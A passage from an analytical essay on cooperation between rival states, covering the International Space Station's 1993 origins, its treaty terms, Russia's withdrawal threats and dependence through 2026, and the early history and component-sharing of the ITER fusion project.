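The bargain fell between the two periods of rivalry in Miller's table, so by those dates it was not a deal between rivals. An analysis that FAS published in December 1993 likewise calls the two countries "former adversaries". Leon Fuerth, Gore's national security adviser and one of the main architects of the invitation, later described the arrangement as a partnership among equals, "one of whom was in trouble".

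American caution had also faded quickly. In July 1991, while the Soviet Union still existed, the United States rejected a proposal to dock a shuttle with Mir, reportedly because the Defense, State and Commerce departments worried about security and technology transfer. Less than a year later, President Bush and Yeltsin agreed to such a docking.

The military relationship changed less. Each country kept thousands of nuclear warheads, chiefly to deter the other, so Russia arguably still met the military planning part of the definition of a rival. But neither government treated the other as its main competitor, and the United States wanted to strengthen Yeltsin rather than contain him. The 1993 bargain is good evidence of what recent enemies can build when relations are warm and one of them is nearly broke, but it is weak evidence that active rivals could begin such a project.

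### Did the money keep Russian engineers from other buyers?

One American motive was fear of what unemployed Russian rocket engineers might do. Intelligence estimates in the early 1990s warned that dictatorships might hire Russian specialists in nuclear weapons and missiles, and officials hoped that station work would keep them busy at home. The concern about technology transfer had shifted from what the Soviets would learn from Americans, which senators had asked about in 1975, to what third countries would buy from Russians.

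Logsdon and Millar asked ten specialists in December 2000 whether the plan had worked. NASA paid for the study but left the editors independent, and the specialists spoke without attribution. Most thought it had helped. One noted that hardly any of the main Russian station contractors had faced American sanctions or public accusations of serious export violations. The Russian Space Agency had set up an export-control department, and most of the exporters among its 104 facilities had staff who handled export questions. The nuclear power industry had a worse record with Iran.

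Others were doubtful. One pointed out that the station could employ only a small part of Russia's rocket workforce and basic ballistic missile technology was fifty years old and widely available. Another suspected that Russian officials had exaggerated the fear of a brain drain to attract dollars. A third thought China's Shenzhou spacecraft was "clearly an upgrade of the Soyuz", which meant that a good deal could pass between Russia and China without Washington noticing. A Wisconsin Project list of press reports also includes Russian help with an Indian submarine-launched missile from the mid-1990s onwards.

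The contractors' clean record is limited evidence that the station money influenced their behavior. NASA and American companies chose to work with Russia's strongest space firms, which had the best legitimate customers and the most to lose from a scandal. These firms might have behaved well without the station, and private American contracts brought them more hard currency than it did. Logsdon and Millar concede that nobody had seriously tried to measure the effect. The station money probably gave some firms a reason to turn down illegitimate customers, but there is no good estimate of how many engineers it kept in Russia.

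### Zarya, Zvezda and the Iran Nonproliferation Act

The first module, Zarya, reached orbit on 20 November 1998. A Moscow company, Khrunichev, built it and a Russian rocket launched it, but the United States paid for it. NASA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998) with the Russian Space Agency lists Zarya as an American element. It had engines, fuel and its own power supply, so it could keep itself and the next module in orbit for a while.

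Russia had to pay for the next Russian-built module, Zvezda, itself. The station needed Zvezda for its first living quarters, life support for three people and the engines that would keep it in orbit. Zvezda's builders had intended it as the core of Mir-2. The memorandum set a target of December 1998 for Zvezda, the first module that Russia itself would provide, and January 1999 for permanent occupation. Zvezda launched in July 2000, about a year and a half late, and the first crew moved in that November.

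Another of GAO's *Space Station* reports attributes the delay to Russia's funding problems and finds that NASA would have to keep planning for further trouble. NASA had a substitute propulsion module built in case Zvezda never arrived, but the substitute never flew. In 1995, Russia had tried to save money by reusing Mir or two of its laboratory modules. As the Los Angeles Times' *Russian Retreat May Jettison Space Station Deal* explained, any big change to the Russian half would affect the whole station, because the electrical, data and structural systems ran through both halves. The partners kept the planned design, so they had to wait.

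Meanwhile Congress had grown impatient about Iran, and the Iran Nonproliferation Act became law in March 2000. It barred the US government from making new payments to Russia for the station unless the president certified that Russia was working to stop weapons transfers to Iran, and that neither the Russian space agency nor any body under it had made such transfers in the past year. The act made an exception for emergencies that threatened the crew.

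Station money had been an inducement, and the act made withholding it a penalty. One of Logsdon and Millar's specialists argued that the penalty would backfire if it punished firms for the conduct of other Russian organisations. Firms that had followed the rules would lose their best reason for doing so, and might turn to India or China.

The act was meant to give the United States leverage over Russia, but the United States gave way first. In 2005 Congress amended it so that NASA could buy seats on Soyuz, because Russia's obligation to carry American crew members without payment was about to end and NASA planned to retire the shuttle. After the last shuttle flight in 2011, those seats were the only way for Americans to reach the station until SpaceX began carrying crews in 2020.

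### Who supplies what

NASA's *The International Space Station* (July 2024 version) describes a station that neither side could run alone, because the Russian segment had the engines and the American segment had most of the electricity.

| Function | Main supplier | What the other side adds |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the orbit and dodging debris | Russia: Zvezda and Progress cargo ships | A limited boost from one American cargo ship |
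| Day-to-day orientation | United States: gyroscopes | Russian thrusters during dockings and when the gyroscopes reach their limits |
| Electricity | United States: large solar arrays | Smaller Russian arrays, which American power supplements |
| Contact with the ground | United States: relay satellites | Russian ground stations and satellites, with less continuous coverage |
| Oxygen and removal of carbon dioxide | Both, with different equipment | Each system backs up the other |
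| Flight control | Houston and Moscow | Each commands its own segment |

The orbit needs raising because even at about 400 kilometres, drag from the thin air slowly pulls the station down. The gyroscopes are heavy spinning wheels that turn the station without using fuel, but each disturbance loads them further until they can absorb no more. Thrusters then have to push against the station so that the wheels can unload.

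The partners came to depend on each other more than the station's designers intended, partly because each government cut its own budget. Under the memorandum, the American arrays were to supply an average of 75 kilowatts, and a Russian Science Power Platform was to supply 19 more and carry thrusters. Russia never launched the platform, so its segment needed American electricity. The United States never launched its planned habitation module or its own four-person rescue craft, so it relied on Soyuz as a lifeboat.

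The division of control extends to the crew. NASA and Roscosmos, the present Russian space agency, do not train their people to run each other's segments without help from someone on board. If something breaks on the American side, only that segment's crew are trained to respond fully, and the same is true of cosmonauts on the Russian side. The two agencies therefore like to have at least one American and one Russian aboard at all times.

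### What the treaty gives each partner

The partners signed the Intergovernmental Agreement (IGA) on 29 January 1998, and it took effect in March 2001, when people were already living on the station. The U.S. Department of State's *Space Station* (1998) prints the full text. Under the agreement, NASA has a separate memorandum with each of the other partner agencies. Ferrazzani and Farand's *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement* compares this arrangement to a wheel with NASA at the hub. At agency level, Russia's rights towards Europe or Japan run through NASA, the only agency that is party to all the memoranda.

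Article 1 gives the United States the "lead role" in overall management and coordination. Under Article 7, this means NASA sets the overall safety requirements, makes sure the parts fit into one system and plans how the whole station operates. The other partners manage their own programmes and write the detailed safety rules for their own elements. A partner may decide a design question alone if it concerns only that partner's element and the agreed documents do not cover it.

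Joint boards decide matters that affect all the partners. Article 7 makes consensus the goal and leaves deadlocks to the memoranda, which generally let the NASA chair decide. Ferrazzani and Farand, both lawyers at the European Space Agency, write that the partnership has made its decisions "without a trace of dispute". Their account is probably too favorable, since they had watched the negotiations from inside and admired the treaty.

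Under Article 5, each partner keeps jurisdiction and control over the elements it registers and over its own nationals anywhere on the station, which limits the American lead. For patent purposes, an invention made in Zvezda counts as made in Russia. Zarya is legally American, even though Moscow's controllers operate it as part of the Russian segment. Each partner also decides whether a proposed use of its own element is "for peaceful purposes", so neither the United States nor Russia has to accept the other's interpretation for its own elements. A partner cannot use this right to deny others the station's shared resources, such as power.

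Article 19 governs what the partners must tell each other and closely follows the practice of Apollo–Soyuz. Partners should normally share the data others need to make parts fit together or keep people safe, without restricting its use. They must also share detailed design and manufacturing data needed for those purposes, but may limit how the receiver uses the data and who else sees it. They exchange classified material only if both sides agree. The article does not require any partner to send data or goods in breach of its own export control laws, so a government can reduce what it shares by changing its own law, without amending the treaty.

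The partners also have few ways to enforce a promise. Article 15 makes every financial obligation subject to the money that a government's own budget process provides. A partner short of funds, as Russia was with Zvezda, has to notify and consult the others. Disputes go to consultation and then, only if the parties concerned agree, to mediation or arbitration.

Any partner can leave on one year's written notice under Article 28, which JAXA's *Article 28 Withdrawal* (1998) reproduces. The partners must then try to agree on terms, but the article does not require them to succeed. Canada is the only country given specific obligations if it leaves. It must make sure that the United States can keep using the Canadian robotic equipment, and must hand over any drawings, software, spares and tools the United States requests. The United States must pay adequate compensation for any elements it takes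 over.

The reason given for requiring Canada to hand over drawings and software is that its contribution is "an essential part" of the station. Yet Article 1 describes the American and Russian elements as the station's foundation, and Article 28 places no such duty on Russia. The most likely explanation is that Russia had more bargaining power. Canada was a close ally supplying robotic arms to a station that others would build, while Russia was supplying engines and life support from an industry that also made missiles, and was unlikely to agree to the same terms.

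### What would happen if Russia left

Suppose Russia gives notice of withdrawal on 1 January because it wants to stop reboosting the station. The treaty still binds it for the next twelve months, and Article 10 requires it to keep its own elements working. It could stop early by citing a shortage of funds, and the others could do little except ask for talks. But suppose it meets this obligation for the year, the talks on terms fail, and it stops all use of its engines the following 1 January. Suppose also that nobody has a replacement ready, although American cargo ships have since begun to do some of the reboosting.

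- On the first day, the station loses its ability to move out of the way of debris. Nothing else need go wrong at once.
- Within days or weeks, probably, the gyroscopes reach their limits. A docking could bring this on sooner, since Russian thrusters normally hold the station steady for arriving ships. Without thrusters to unload the wheels, the controllers in Houston gradually lose their hold on the station's orientation. The solar arrays then no longer face the sun properly, power falls in both segments, and the crews have to leave.
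- Over the following months the orbit sinks, at first by very roughly two kilometres a month and then faster as the air thickens. The pace depends on the sun, because solar activity makes the upper atmosphere swell.
- After something like one to two years, about 420 tonnes of hardware re-enter with nobody steering. As SpacePolicyOnline's *Rogozin Again Calls for Lifting Sanctions to Preserve ISS Partnership* notes, pieces could fall anywhere between 51.6 degrees north and 51.6 degrees south, a band that includes most of the world's people.

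Losing control of the station's orientation would be a more immediate danger than losing altitude. If Russia stopped only the reboosts and kept using its thrusters to correct the orientation, crews could stay for many months while the partners looked for another source of thrust.

The United States would lose its laboratory and the tens of billions of dollars it had put in. Europe, Japan and Canada would lose theirs too, although they had no part in the dispute. Russia would lose the centrepiece of its civil space programme. It could not detach its own segment and fly it separately, because the two segments share power, data and software, and NASA says they were not designed to be separated. The American-owned Zarya module also sits between Zvezda and the rest of the station.

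If Russia left the partnership, it could still owe compensation to people on the ground, because its duties under the international convention on damage from space objects would survive withdrawal. Its former partners would find it hard to claim for the station itself, because all the partners have waived claims against one another for lost property, and that waiver also outlasts withdrawal. The waiver makes an exception for wilful misconduct, but lawyers could dispute whether Russia switching off its own engines would qualify.

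The United States can make a similar threat, because it could stop sending power to the Russian segment, and Moscow would then struggle to run the modules that hold the engines. Either side can therefore wreck the station, but neither can take it over. A state that abandons the station also gains no lead over anyone, unlike the racing states in the first section's example. Both governments have therefore had strong reasons to keep the station flying, even when Russian officials were threatening to leave.

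### Divided control, with a strong mutual dependence

Control of the station is divided. Joint boards plan and coordinate, but national control centres send the commands to the hardware. Moscow has authority over Zvezda without needing Houston's permission, and an American chair who wins an argument on a joint board still cannot take command of Russian engines.

Neither side can keep the whole station flying without the other, so the physical system meets the definition of shared control in practice. But this dependence only lets each side threaten to withhold its cooperation. Moscow cannot use it to direct what happens in the American laboratory, nor can Washington use it to decide what Russia does with its rockets elsewhere.

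The partners could accept this partly because neither country would have endangered the other by owning the station outright. The militarily important part of the bargain was the expertise in Russia's rocket industry, which Russia never placed under joint control. Russia kept the factories and engineers and promised to be careful about whom it sold to.

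## Russia's threats to leave the station, 2014 to 2026

Russian officials threatened to quit the space station, or to withhold something it needed, in 2014, 2021 and 2022. The station treaty requires a partner to give a year's written notice before leaving, and Russia has never done so. The threats may still have won concessions, since a threat can do that without being carried out.

| When | What Russian officials said | Formal notice to leave | What Russia did |
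|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 2014 | No engines for American military launches, no seats on Soyuz, no station after 2020 | None | Kept selling both, and agreed in 2015 to stay until 2024 |
| April 2021 | Russia could quit in 2025 | None | Stayed |
| February–April 2022 | The station might fall out of control, and normal cooperation required an end to sanctions | None | Kept running its segment, but stopped selling rocket engines to the United States |
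| July 2022 | Russia had decided to leave "after 2024" | None | Agreed in 2023 to stay until 2028 |

### 2014: the trampoline and the engines

In the spring of 2014 the United States and its allies imposed sanctions on Russia for annexing Crimea. The American list included Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister who oversaw Russia's space and arms industries. On 29 April he suggested that the United States send its astronauts to the station by trampoline. Two weeks later he said that Russia would stop selling RD-180 engines for military launches and would refuse an American request to run the station beyond 2020.

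Russia aimed both threats at real weaknesses. Soyuz was still the only way for Americans to reach the station. The RD-180 powered the Atlas V, one of two rockets that United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, used to launch most large American military satellites.

Russia carried out neither threat. According to *Thanks, Dmitry!*, a 2021 commentary in The Space Review, NASA bought seats without a break and engine deliveries continued. The only interruption to the engine trade that spring came from an American judge, who barred ULA from buying engines for about a week in case the money reached Rogozin. The judge was hearing a lawsuit in which SpaceX sued the Air Force for a chance to compete with ULA. NASA suspended most of its contacts with Russia that April but exempted the station.

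The threats strengthened the case in Washington for paying American companies to carry astronauts. Congress had given commercial crew, NASA's programme for doing this, less than half of what the agency requested in 2012 and less than two-thirds in 2013. For 2015 it provided $805 million of the $848 million requested. The Space Review is probably too generous in giving Rogozin much of the credit, because Congress had already raised the figure to $696 million for 2014, months before he spoke.

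His threat to cut off engine supplies had a clearer effect. Congress restricted the use of Russian engines for military launches and paid for work on replacements. ULA, one of Russia's best foreign customers, chose an American engine, Blue Origin's BE-4, for its new Vulcan rocket, which first flew in January 2024. The Air Force also settled with SpaceX and opened some launches to competition.

### What NASA paid for a seat

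The rising price of Soyuz seats is the best evidence that Russia profited from American dependence. NASA bought its cheapest seats while the shuttle was still flying, for about $21 million each. A contract signed in 2013 put the price at $70.7 million, and by the end of the decade it was about $86 million. The last seat NASA bought, for a flight in October 2020, cost $90.25 million.

NASA's inspector general reported in 2019 that the agency had bought 70 Soyuz seats for a total of $3.9 billion. At the lowest price NASA paid, they would have cost about $1.5 billion, so the price increases cost it up to $2.4 billion. Inflation and higher costs would have accounted for some of that anyway, and a sole supplier can usually raise its prices without making threats. But the inspector general estimated that a seat on SpaceX's Crew Dragon would cost about $55 million, which suggests that NASA was paying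 Russia well above a fair price by the end.

Most of the increase had also happened before Russia annexed Crimea. Russia got its money through ordinary contract negotiations, and Rogozin's threats seem to have added little.

### 2022: a falling station and a demand to lift sanctions

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, President Biden announced export controls and said they would degrade Russia's aerospace industry, including its space programme. Rogozin, who by then ran Roscosmos, asked on Twitter who would save the station from an uncontrolled fall onto the United States or Europe if Washington blocked cooperation. He added, wrongly, that the station did not fly over Russia, so Russia faced none of the risk. The station's orbit crosses southern Russia, though not Moscow.

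Scientific American's *Russia Plans to Leave the International Space Station after 2024* recounts that Rogozin then posted a video of technicians taping over the American and Japanese flags on a Soyuz rocket that was due to launch satellites for a British internet company. The launch never took place. Russian state media circulated another video, in which cosmonauts left the American astronaut Mark Vande Hei behind in orbit, but he came home on a Soyuz on 30 March, as planned.

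Rogozin did carry out one threat. In March 2022 he stopped rocket engine sales to the United States and suggested that Americans fly on broomsticks. ULA already had all the RD-180 engines it needed. Northrop Grumman had enough of a related Russian engine for only two more flights of Antares, the rocket that launched its Cygnus cargo ships to the station, so it booked Cygnus launches on SpaceX's Falcon 9. Russia was willing to cut off a supply when this did not endanger its own hardware in orbit, and by then the Americans had another rocket.

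In March Rogozin also wrote to the American, European and Canadian space agencies, asking them to get sanctions lifted from companies that worked on the station. On 2 April he said that normal relations between the partners would be possible only after a complete and unconditional end to the sanctions. Bill Nelson, the head of NASA, replied that American export controls already allowed the cooperation needed to run the station safely. Russia stayed in the partnership even though the sanctions remained in place.

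President Putin dismissed Rogozin on 15 July. On the same day, NASA and Roscosmos announced that they would swap seats without payment, with Americans flying on Soyuz and Russians on Crew Dragon. Both segments would then still have trained crew if either craft was grounded. That December, the Soyuz that had brought up Frank Rubio, the first American to fly under the swap, lost its coolant. Russia sent an empty Soyuz to replace it, and in the meantime NASA moved Rubio's seat liner into a docked Dragon so that he could escape in an emergency.

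### "After 2024"

On 26 July 2022, eleven days after the swap was announced, Yuri Borisov, the new head of Roscosmos, told Putin that "the decision to leave the station after 2024 has been made". He had said much the same in April 2021 as deputy prime minister, when he complained of growing technical faults and suggested that Russia build its own station.

News outlets reported that Russia was quitting. NASA officials at a station conference in Washington that morning said they had received nothing official. By Friday Borisov was saying on Russian television, "We just said that after 2024 we are starting the exit process." According to The Space Review's *ISS in the balance*, he also confirmed that Russia had not notified its partners and said it would do so one or perhaps two years before leaving.

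His original statement committed Russia to very little, because the partners had then agreed to run the station only until 2024 and any departure would have come after that. Scott Pace, who had run the White House space council under President Trump, told Scientific American that hearing Russia reaffirm its commitment through 2024 was helpful for planning. In April 2023 NASA announced that Russia had agreed to continue until 2028, while Europe, Japan and Canada had agreed to 2030.

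### The extension to 2030

Borisov's successor, Dmitry Bakanov, said in the summer of 2025 that he and American officials had agreed to run the station until 2028 and then begin bringing it down. On 14 July 2026 he announced a two-year extension, to 2030. A Soyuz had just delivered two Russians and an American to the station, and Jared Isaacman, the head of NASA, had attended the launch at Baikonur in Kazakhstan. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026), Isaacman said the talks had also touched on technical standards that both countries could use on their future stations.

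The two sides signed nothing that day, and Bakanov could not say when they would, the Russian military broadcaster Телеканал «Звезда» reported in *Россия и США договорились продолжить совместную работу на МКС до 2030 года* (2026). His later statements were hard to reconcile. In August he spoke of the extension as settled. On 11 September he said that Russia would extend but that there was no actual agreement yet, Казаков reported in *Баканов заявил, что окончательных договоренностей с США о МКС пока нет* (2026). On 28 October he said that the Americans had asked for 2030 and that the station would come down in 2031 or 2032. The same day the first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, said Russia was discussing operations until 2032, according to РИА Новости's *Баканов прокомментировал просьбу США о продлении работы МКС* (2026).

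On 12 November a NASA spokesman, Joshua Finch, confirmed that the two agencies had extended the seat swap, and said it kept people aboard who were trained for critical maintenance and spacewalks (Lenta.ru, *НАСА и «Роскосмос» продлили соглашение о перекрестных полетах на МКС*, 2026). How long the extension lasts is less clear. Bakanov said in October that the joint flights would run until 2030 (Кашеварова, *Баканов напомнил о продолжении совместных с США проектов в космосе*, 2026), but NASA's station manager, Dana Weigel, said in August that the agencies usually arrange them 12 to 18 months ahead (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, *美航空航天局计划将与俄航天集团的交叉飞行协议延长一年至一年半*, 2026).

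Bakanov stressed that the Americans had asked for the extra years. If Russia were using that request as leverage, it would probably have demanded something in return, but no such demand has become public. He may simply have wanted Russians to see the extension as a favour to Washington.

### The leaking tunnel

The most serious dispute of 2026 was about a few small cracks in a short tunnel at the rear of the Russian module Zvezda. The tunnel, known as the PrK, leads to a docking port for cargo ships and has leaked air since 2019. The leak peaked at 1.7 kilograms a day, and NASA's auditors rate it the highest safety risk on the station, according to Space Daily's *A Russian module called Zvezda has been venting the space station's air* (2026). Crews limit the danger by keeping the hatch to the tunnel shut except when unloading cargo.

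The two agencies have never agreed on how dangerous the cracks are. In November 2024, Bob Cabana, a former astronaut who led a NASA advisory committee on the station, said that the Russians thought it was safe to carry on, the Americans thought it was unsafe, and neither could prove its case to the other.

On 5 June 2026, after new leaks, Roscosmos decided to attempt a bigger repair. NASA had no authority to stop it, since Zvezda is Russian. It could give orders only to its own crew members, so it told five people to get into the docked Dragon and be ready to leave. Shortly afterwards, controllers in Houston told them to come out because "our Russian colleagues have elected to perform measurements only today". In *Astronauts take shelter on the International Space Station because of air leaks*, Billings (2026) suggests that the order to shelter may have come from a misunderstanding between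 the two control centres. A Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *Astronauts take shelter as air leaks worsen on International Space Station* (2026), links it to a disagreement about how to repair the cracks, and both explanations could be true.

Roscosmos said the leak posed no danger to the crew. Jonathan McDowell, an astrophysicist who tracks spacecraft, told Billings that the station's reserves could easily replace the lost air. He worried about a small crack suddenly becoming a large one, which he thought was unlikely but could destroy the station. Two weeks later the agencies still disagreed about the tunnel's future, according to The News International's *International Space Station leak crisis* (2026). Sealing it permanently would leave the station with one fewer Russian docking port.

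The episode shows a limit of divided control that the treaty's drafters could hardly have avoided. A crack in Zvezda could kill everyone aboard, but Russia alone decides how to repair it. The arrangement worked in June because NASA had its own spacecraft docked and ready, whereas ten years earlier its astronauts would have had to shelter in a Soyuz.

### The launch pad at Baikonur

A launch pad accident stopped Russian flights to the station for a time, which the threats had not done. On 27 November 2025 a Soyuz carrying two cosmonauts and the NASA astronaut Chris Williams reached orbit safely, but during the launch a heavy service platform fell into the trench below the rocket. Russia had no other pad ready to launch crews or Progress cargo ships to the station.

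Progress flights resumed in March 2026, and The Moscow Times has reported that Roscosmos finished repairing the pad. The Soyuz that Isaacman watched in July also launched from Baikonur. But for nearly four months, Russia could not have sent up more fuel for the station's engines or a replacement Soyuz like the one it sent for Rubio. The accident showed that Russia, the partner supposed to provide the engines, had little launch capacity in reserve.

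### How the United States reduced its dependence

| What the United States needed | In 2014 | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transport for crews | Soyuz | Crew Dragon, with some seats swapped |
| Engines for military launches | RD-180 for the Atlas V | American engines on Vulcan and SpaceX rockets |
| Raising the station's orbit | Russia | Mostly Russia, with help from Cygnus and Dragon |
| Thrust to unload the gyroscopes | Russia | Russia |
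| Bringing the station down | Russian Progress ships, in the plans of the time | An American vehicle, still being built |

Crew Dragon did the most to reduce Russia's leverage. It first carried astronauts in May 2020, and NASA stopped buying Soyuz seats soon afterwards, so when Rogozin made his threats in 2022, he no longer had any control over whether Americans could reach the station or get home.

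Developing American ways to raise the station's orbit took longer. Northrop Grumman's Cygnus made its first regular reboost in June 2022, four months after Rogozin asked who would save the station. SpaceX tried a reboost with a cargo Dragon in November 2024, and in August 2025 it launched another Dragon carrying two extra engines with their own fuel tanks in its trunk, the unpressurised section at the back. These ships can slow the station's fall for months at a time, but they do not replace the Russian thrusters that unload the gyroscopes, so they would not save the station if Russia left.

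To prevent an uncontrolled fall, NASA ordered a deorbit vehicle from SpaceX in June 2024 for up to $843 million. It is a Dragon with many more engines and about six times the usual fuel, meant to steer the empty station into a remote part of the ocean. The partners had earlier planned to use several Progress ships. Weigel said in October 2026 that the vehicle would be ready in the second half of 2028 (Кафа's *Международную космическую станцию затопят в 2031 году*, 2026). NASA and Roscosmos will still have to work together to bring the station down, and in August Bakanov said they were discussing who would take responsibility for which segment (Вести.ru's *Баканов заявил, что Роскосмос и NASA обсуждают условия сведения МКС с орбиты*).

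Russia has not become less dependent in the same way. It had planned to add a large power module to its segment, which would have reduced its need for American electricity, but in 2021 it decided to keep the module for its own future station.

### Did dependence give Russia leverage?

Russia had commercial leverage because for nine years it was the only seller of the crew flights NASA needed to reach the station, and it charged accordingly. The United States had changed its law in 2005 so that NASA could keep buying from Russia.

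Dependence also gave the station some protection from American sanctions. NASA exempted the station when it suspended other work with Russia in 2014, and Nelson pointed to a similar exemption in 2022. It is hard to call this a Russian victory, because the exemption protected an American laboratory as much as a Russian one and was already in place when Rogozin issued his demand.

He won no concessions on the larger question of sanctions, either in 2014, when Russia's position was strongest, or in 2022, most likely because few people in Washington believed him. Russia would have lost its own station too if it had carried out the threat. A threat to raise the price of a seat was easy to believe because Russia would lose nothing by doing it.

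Russia also weakened its leverage by using it. High seat prices and the scare of 2014 gave Congress reasons to pay for substitutes, which took away Russia's best customers. Hold-up works best on a partner that lacks the time or money to find an alternative. The United States had both time and money, although its first crewed Dragon flight still came six years after the trampoline joke.

The United States and Russia kept the station running during the war in Ukraine, even while the United States was arming Ukraine. No American official is known to have threatened to cut off the Russian segment's electricity. Mutual dependence is a good explanation for this restraint, but not the only possible one, because each side may have had its own reasons to stay.

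### Why Russia has stayed

The simplest explanation for why Russia has stayed is that it has no other station of its own. In 2022 its planned national station was unlikely to have any modules in orbit before the end of the decade, so leaving early would have halted Russian human spaceflight for years. Russia now expects to launch the first module in 2028 (Бурков, *Роскосмос назвал ориентировочные годы затопления МКС*). Russia's extensions of its participation in the ISS fit this explanation fairly well, since it has never agreed to an exit date that would clearly leave its cosmonauts without a station. The explanation would look much weaker if Russia had a working station of its own and still stayed on the ISS.

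Scott Kelly, a retired astronaut who spent nearly a year aboard, thinks Russia stays for prestige. He predicted in 2022 that it would remain for as long as it had the money, since the station gives Putin credibility at home and abroad. Borisov's remarks partly support this. He said Russia saw no further scientific benefit in staying until 2030, so it must have had another reason to stay. But Bakanov said in August 2026 that people often ask why Russia works with the Americans at all, and answered that neither side could manage on the station without the other (Infox.ru's *Дмитрий Баканов озвучил важную деталь о сотрудничестве России и США на МКС* (2026)). He would hardly need to defend the partnership on grounds of safety if it were a great source of pride at home.

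NASA's payments for seats ended in 2020, and Russia has stayed for six years without them, so the revenue was probably not its main reason for staying. Staying may still save money, because it lets Russia build its own station more slowly and spread out the cost, which Roscosmos put at about 609 billion roubles in 2024 (roughly $7 billion at the time). Russian budget papers could show whether officials delayed the new station because staying on the ISS was cheap, or extended their stay because the new station was already late.

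Bakanov's answer is an argument from technical lock-in, the dependence built into the hardware of the two segments. Lock-in explains why both sides kept to routine when relations were at their worst. It explains the extensions less well, because the partners could have agreed to bring the station down together in 2024 or 2028, so someone must also have wanted to keep it in orbit longer.

The lack of a replacement station and technical lock-in explain most of what Russia has done. Russia keeps agreeing to extensions because it has nowhere else to go, and lock-in keeps it from leaving before they end. The first module of its planned station and the American deorbit vehicle should help distinguish between these explanations. If Russia gives notice once it has somewhere else for its cosmonauts to live, the lack of a replacement was probably what kept it. If it becomes more cooperative or more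 difficult once the Americans can steer the station themselves, lock-in mattered more than its officials have suggested in speeches. But both craft are due in 2028, and if they arrive together, it will be hard to tell which one changed Russia's behavior.

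## ITER: seven members building one reactor

The space station's partners joined national segments and kept command of them, whereas ITER's members are building a single machine in which one magnet may contain material from several countries. No member could take back what it contributed, and an international organisation with its own staff will run the reactor.

### What a tokamak does

ITER is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold gas so hot that the nuclei of its atoms fuse and release energy. The fuel is deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other and fuse only at very high speed, which in ITER means a temperature of about 150 million °C. ITER's *FAQs* describe a run in roughly this order:

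1. Operators let a few grams of fuel gas into the chamber.
2. A changing current in the central solenoid, a tall magnet standing in the hole of the ring, sets up a voltage that tears electrons off the atoms. The gas becomes a plasma, which magnetic fields can hold away from the walls.
3. A current in the plasma heats it part of the way, and three outside heating systems do the rest.
4. Pairs of nuclei fuse, and each pair produces a helium nucleus and a neutron. The neutron has no charge, so it escapes the magnetic field with four-fifths of the energy. The helium stays inside and heats the plasma with the remaining fifth.

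Physicists measure performance by Q, the fusion power divided by the heating power that goes into the plasma. ITER is meant to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a Q of 10. The helium would then supply another 100 megawatts of heat, so the plasma would provide two-thirds of its own heating (the share is Q ÷ (Q + 5)). Physicists call a plasma "burning" when it provides more than half of its own heating, and no tokamak has produced one. The tokamak record is a Q of 0.67, which the European machine JET reached in the 1990s.

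ITER will not generate electricity. At the 30 per cent efficiency that its FAQs assume for a power plant, its 500 megawatts of heat would yield about 150 megawatts of electricity. The site will draw at least 120 megawatts when the tokamak is running and up to 620 for short peaks, so a commercial plant would have to produce much more electricity relative to what it uses.

### From secret research to a joint design

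The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all began fusion research in secret, partly because the neutrons could have made material for bombs. By the late 1950s they had found fusion so hard that there seemed to be little worth keeping secret. In April 1956 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, came to Britain with Nikita Khrushchev and lectured on Soviet fusion work at Harwell, the British nuclear laboratory. The three countries made most of their magnetic fusion research public at a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1958.

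Ten years later Soviet physicists announced that T-3, a tokamak at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, had reached about 10 million degrees, far hotter than comparable Western machines. Many Western physicists doubted the claim because the Soviets had measured the temperature indirectly. Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet work, invited a team from Britain's Culham laboratory to check.

In 1969 British scientists took several tonnes of equipment to Moscow, including a powerful laser. They fired the laser into the plasma and recorded the light its electrons scattered. Moving electrons shift the wavelength of the light they scatter, so a hotter plasma produces a wider spread of wavelengths. The results confirmed the temperature the Soviets had claimed, and Princeton soon rebuilt its main fusion machine as a tokamak.

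The visit let Western scientists check a rival's result at the institute where the Soviet Union had developed its first atomic bomb. Sceptics accepted the result because the visitors had brought their own instruments. The exchange, which would have been hard to imagine in missile research, earned the Soviets credibility and gave the West a better design.

In 1973 Nixon and Brezhnev agreed to cooperate on fusion. According to ITER's *40 years ago in Geneva*, this led to INTOR, a study of an international reactor whose teams met in Vienna two to four times a year but never reached the design phase. Then Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist and friend of Mikhail Gorbachev, helped put fusion on the agenda for Gorbachev's first summit with Ronald Reagan. Their joint statement of 21 November 1985 called for the "widest practicable development of international cooperation" in fusion. The fusion point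 was the last of 13 in the statement and did not commit either side to a machine, a site or a budget.

A year later, according to ITER's *History*, the Soviet Union, the United States, Japan and Euratom, the European Community's atomic energy body, agreed to design a reactor together. Design work ran from 1988 to 2001. The United States withdrew in 1998, when money was short in several participating countries, and finished its remaining technology work by mid-1999, according to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics. The others cut the cost of the design and carried on. The United States rejoined in 2003, after a panel of its National Academy of Sciences strongly endorsed doing so.

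China and South Korea joined in 2003. Late that year the members began negotiating over a site, and according to ITER they took 18 months to agree unanimously. Japan gave up its own candidate in favour of Cadarache in southern France. In return it got extra contracts and staff posts, along with research facilities that Europe helped to pay for. India joined later in 2005, after the site was settled.

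The American departure cost the United States little because nobody had yet started building. The 2006 treaty made leaving much more expensive.

### How the members build a magnet together

ITER's *Plant Description Document* (2001) already assumed that the parties would contribute mainly in kind, and about nine-tenths of contributions now take this form. One example is the toroidal field coils, 18 D-shaped superconducting magnets that circle the chamber and weigh about 330 tonnes each.

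1. **Allocation.** The members divided up the components by estimated value. Six of them (all but India) took shares of the superconducting cable for these coils, and Europe and Japan took the winding.
2. **Agreement.** The ITER Organization signs a Procurement Arrangement with each member's national agency, setting out the technical specifications and how the work will be managed. There are about 140 of these for the whole project.
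3. **Manufacture.** The agency hires companies at home. Some make strands containing niobium and tin, twist them into cable and enclose it in steel. Others wind the cable into shape and bake it for weeks. Baking turns the metals into a superconductor but also makes it brittle, so the winding has to come first.
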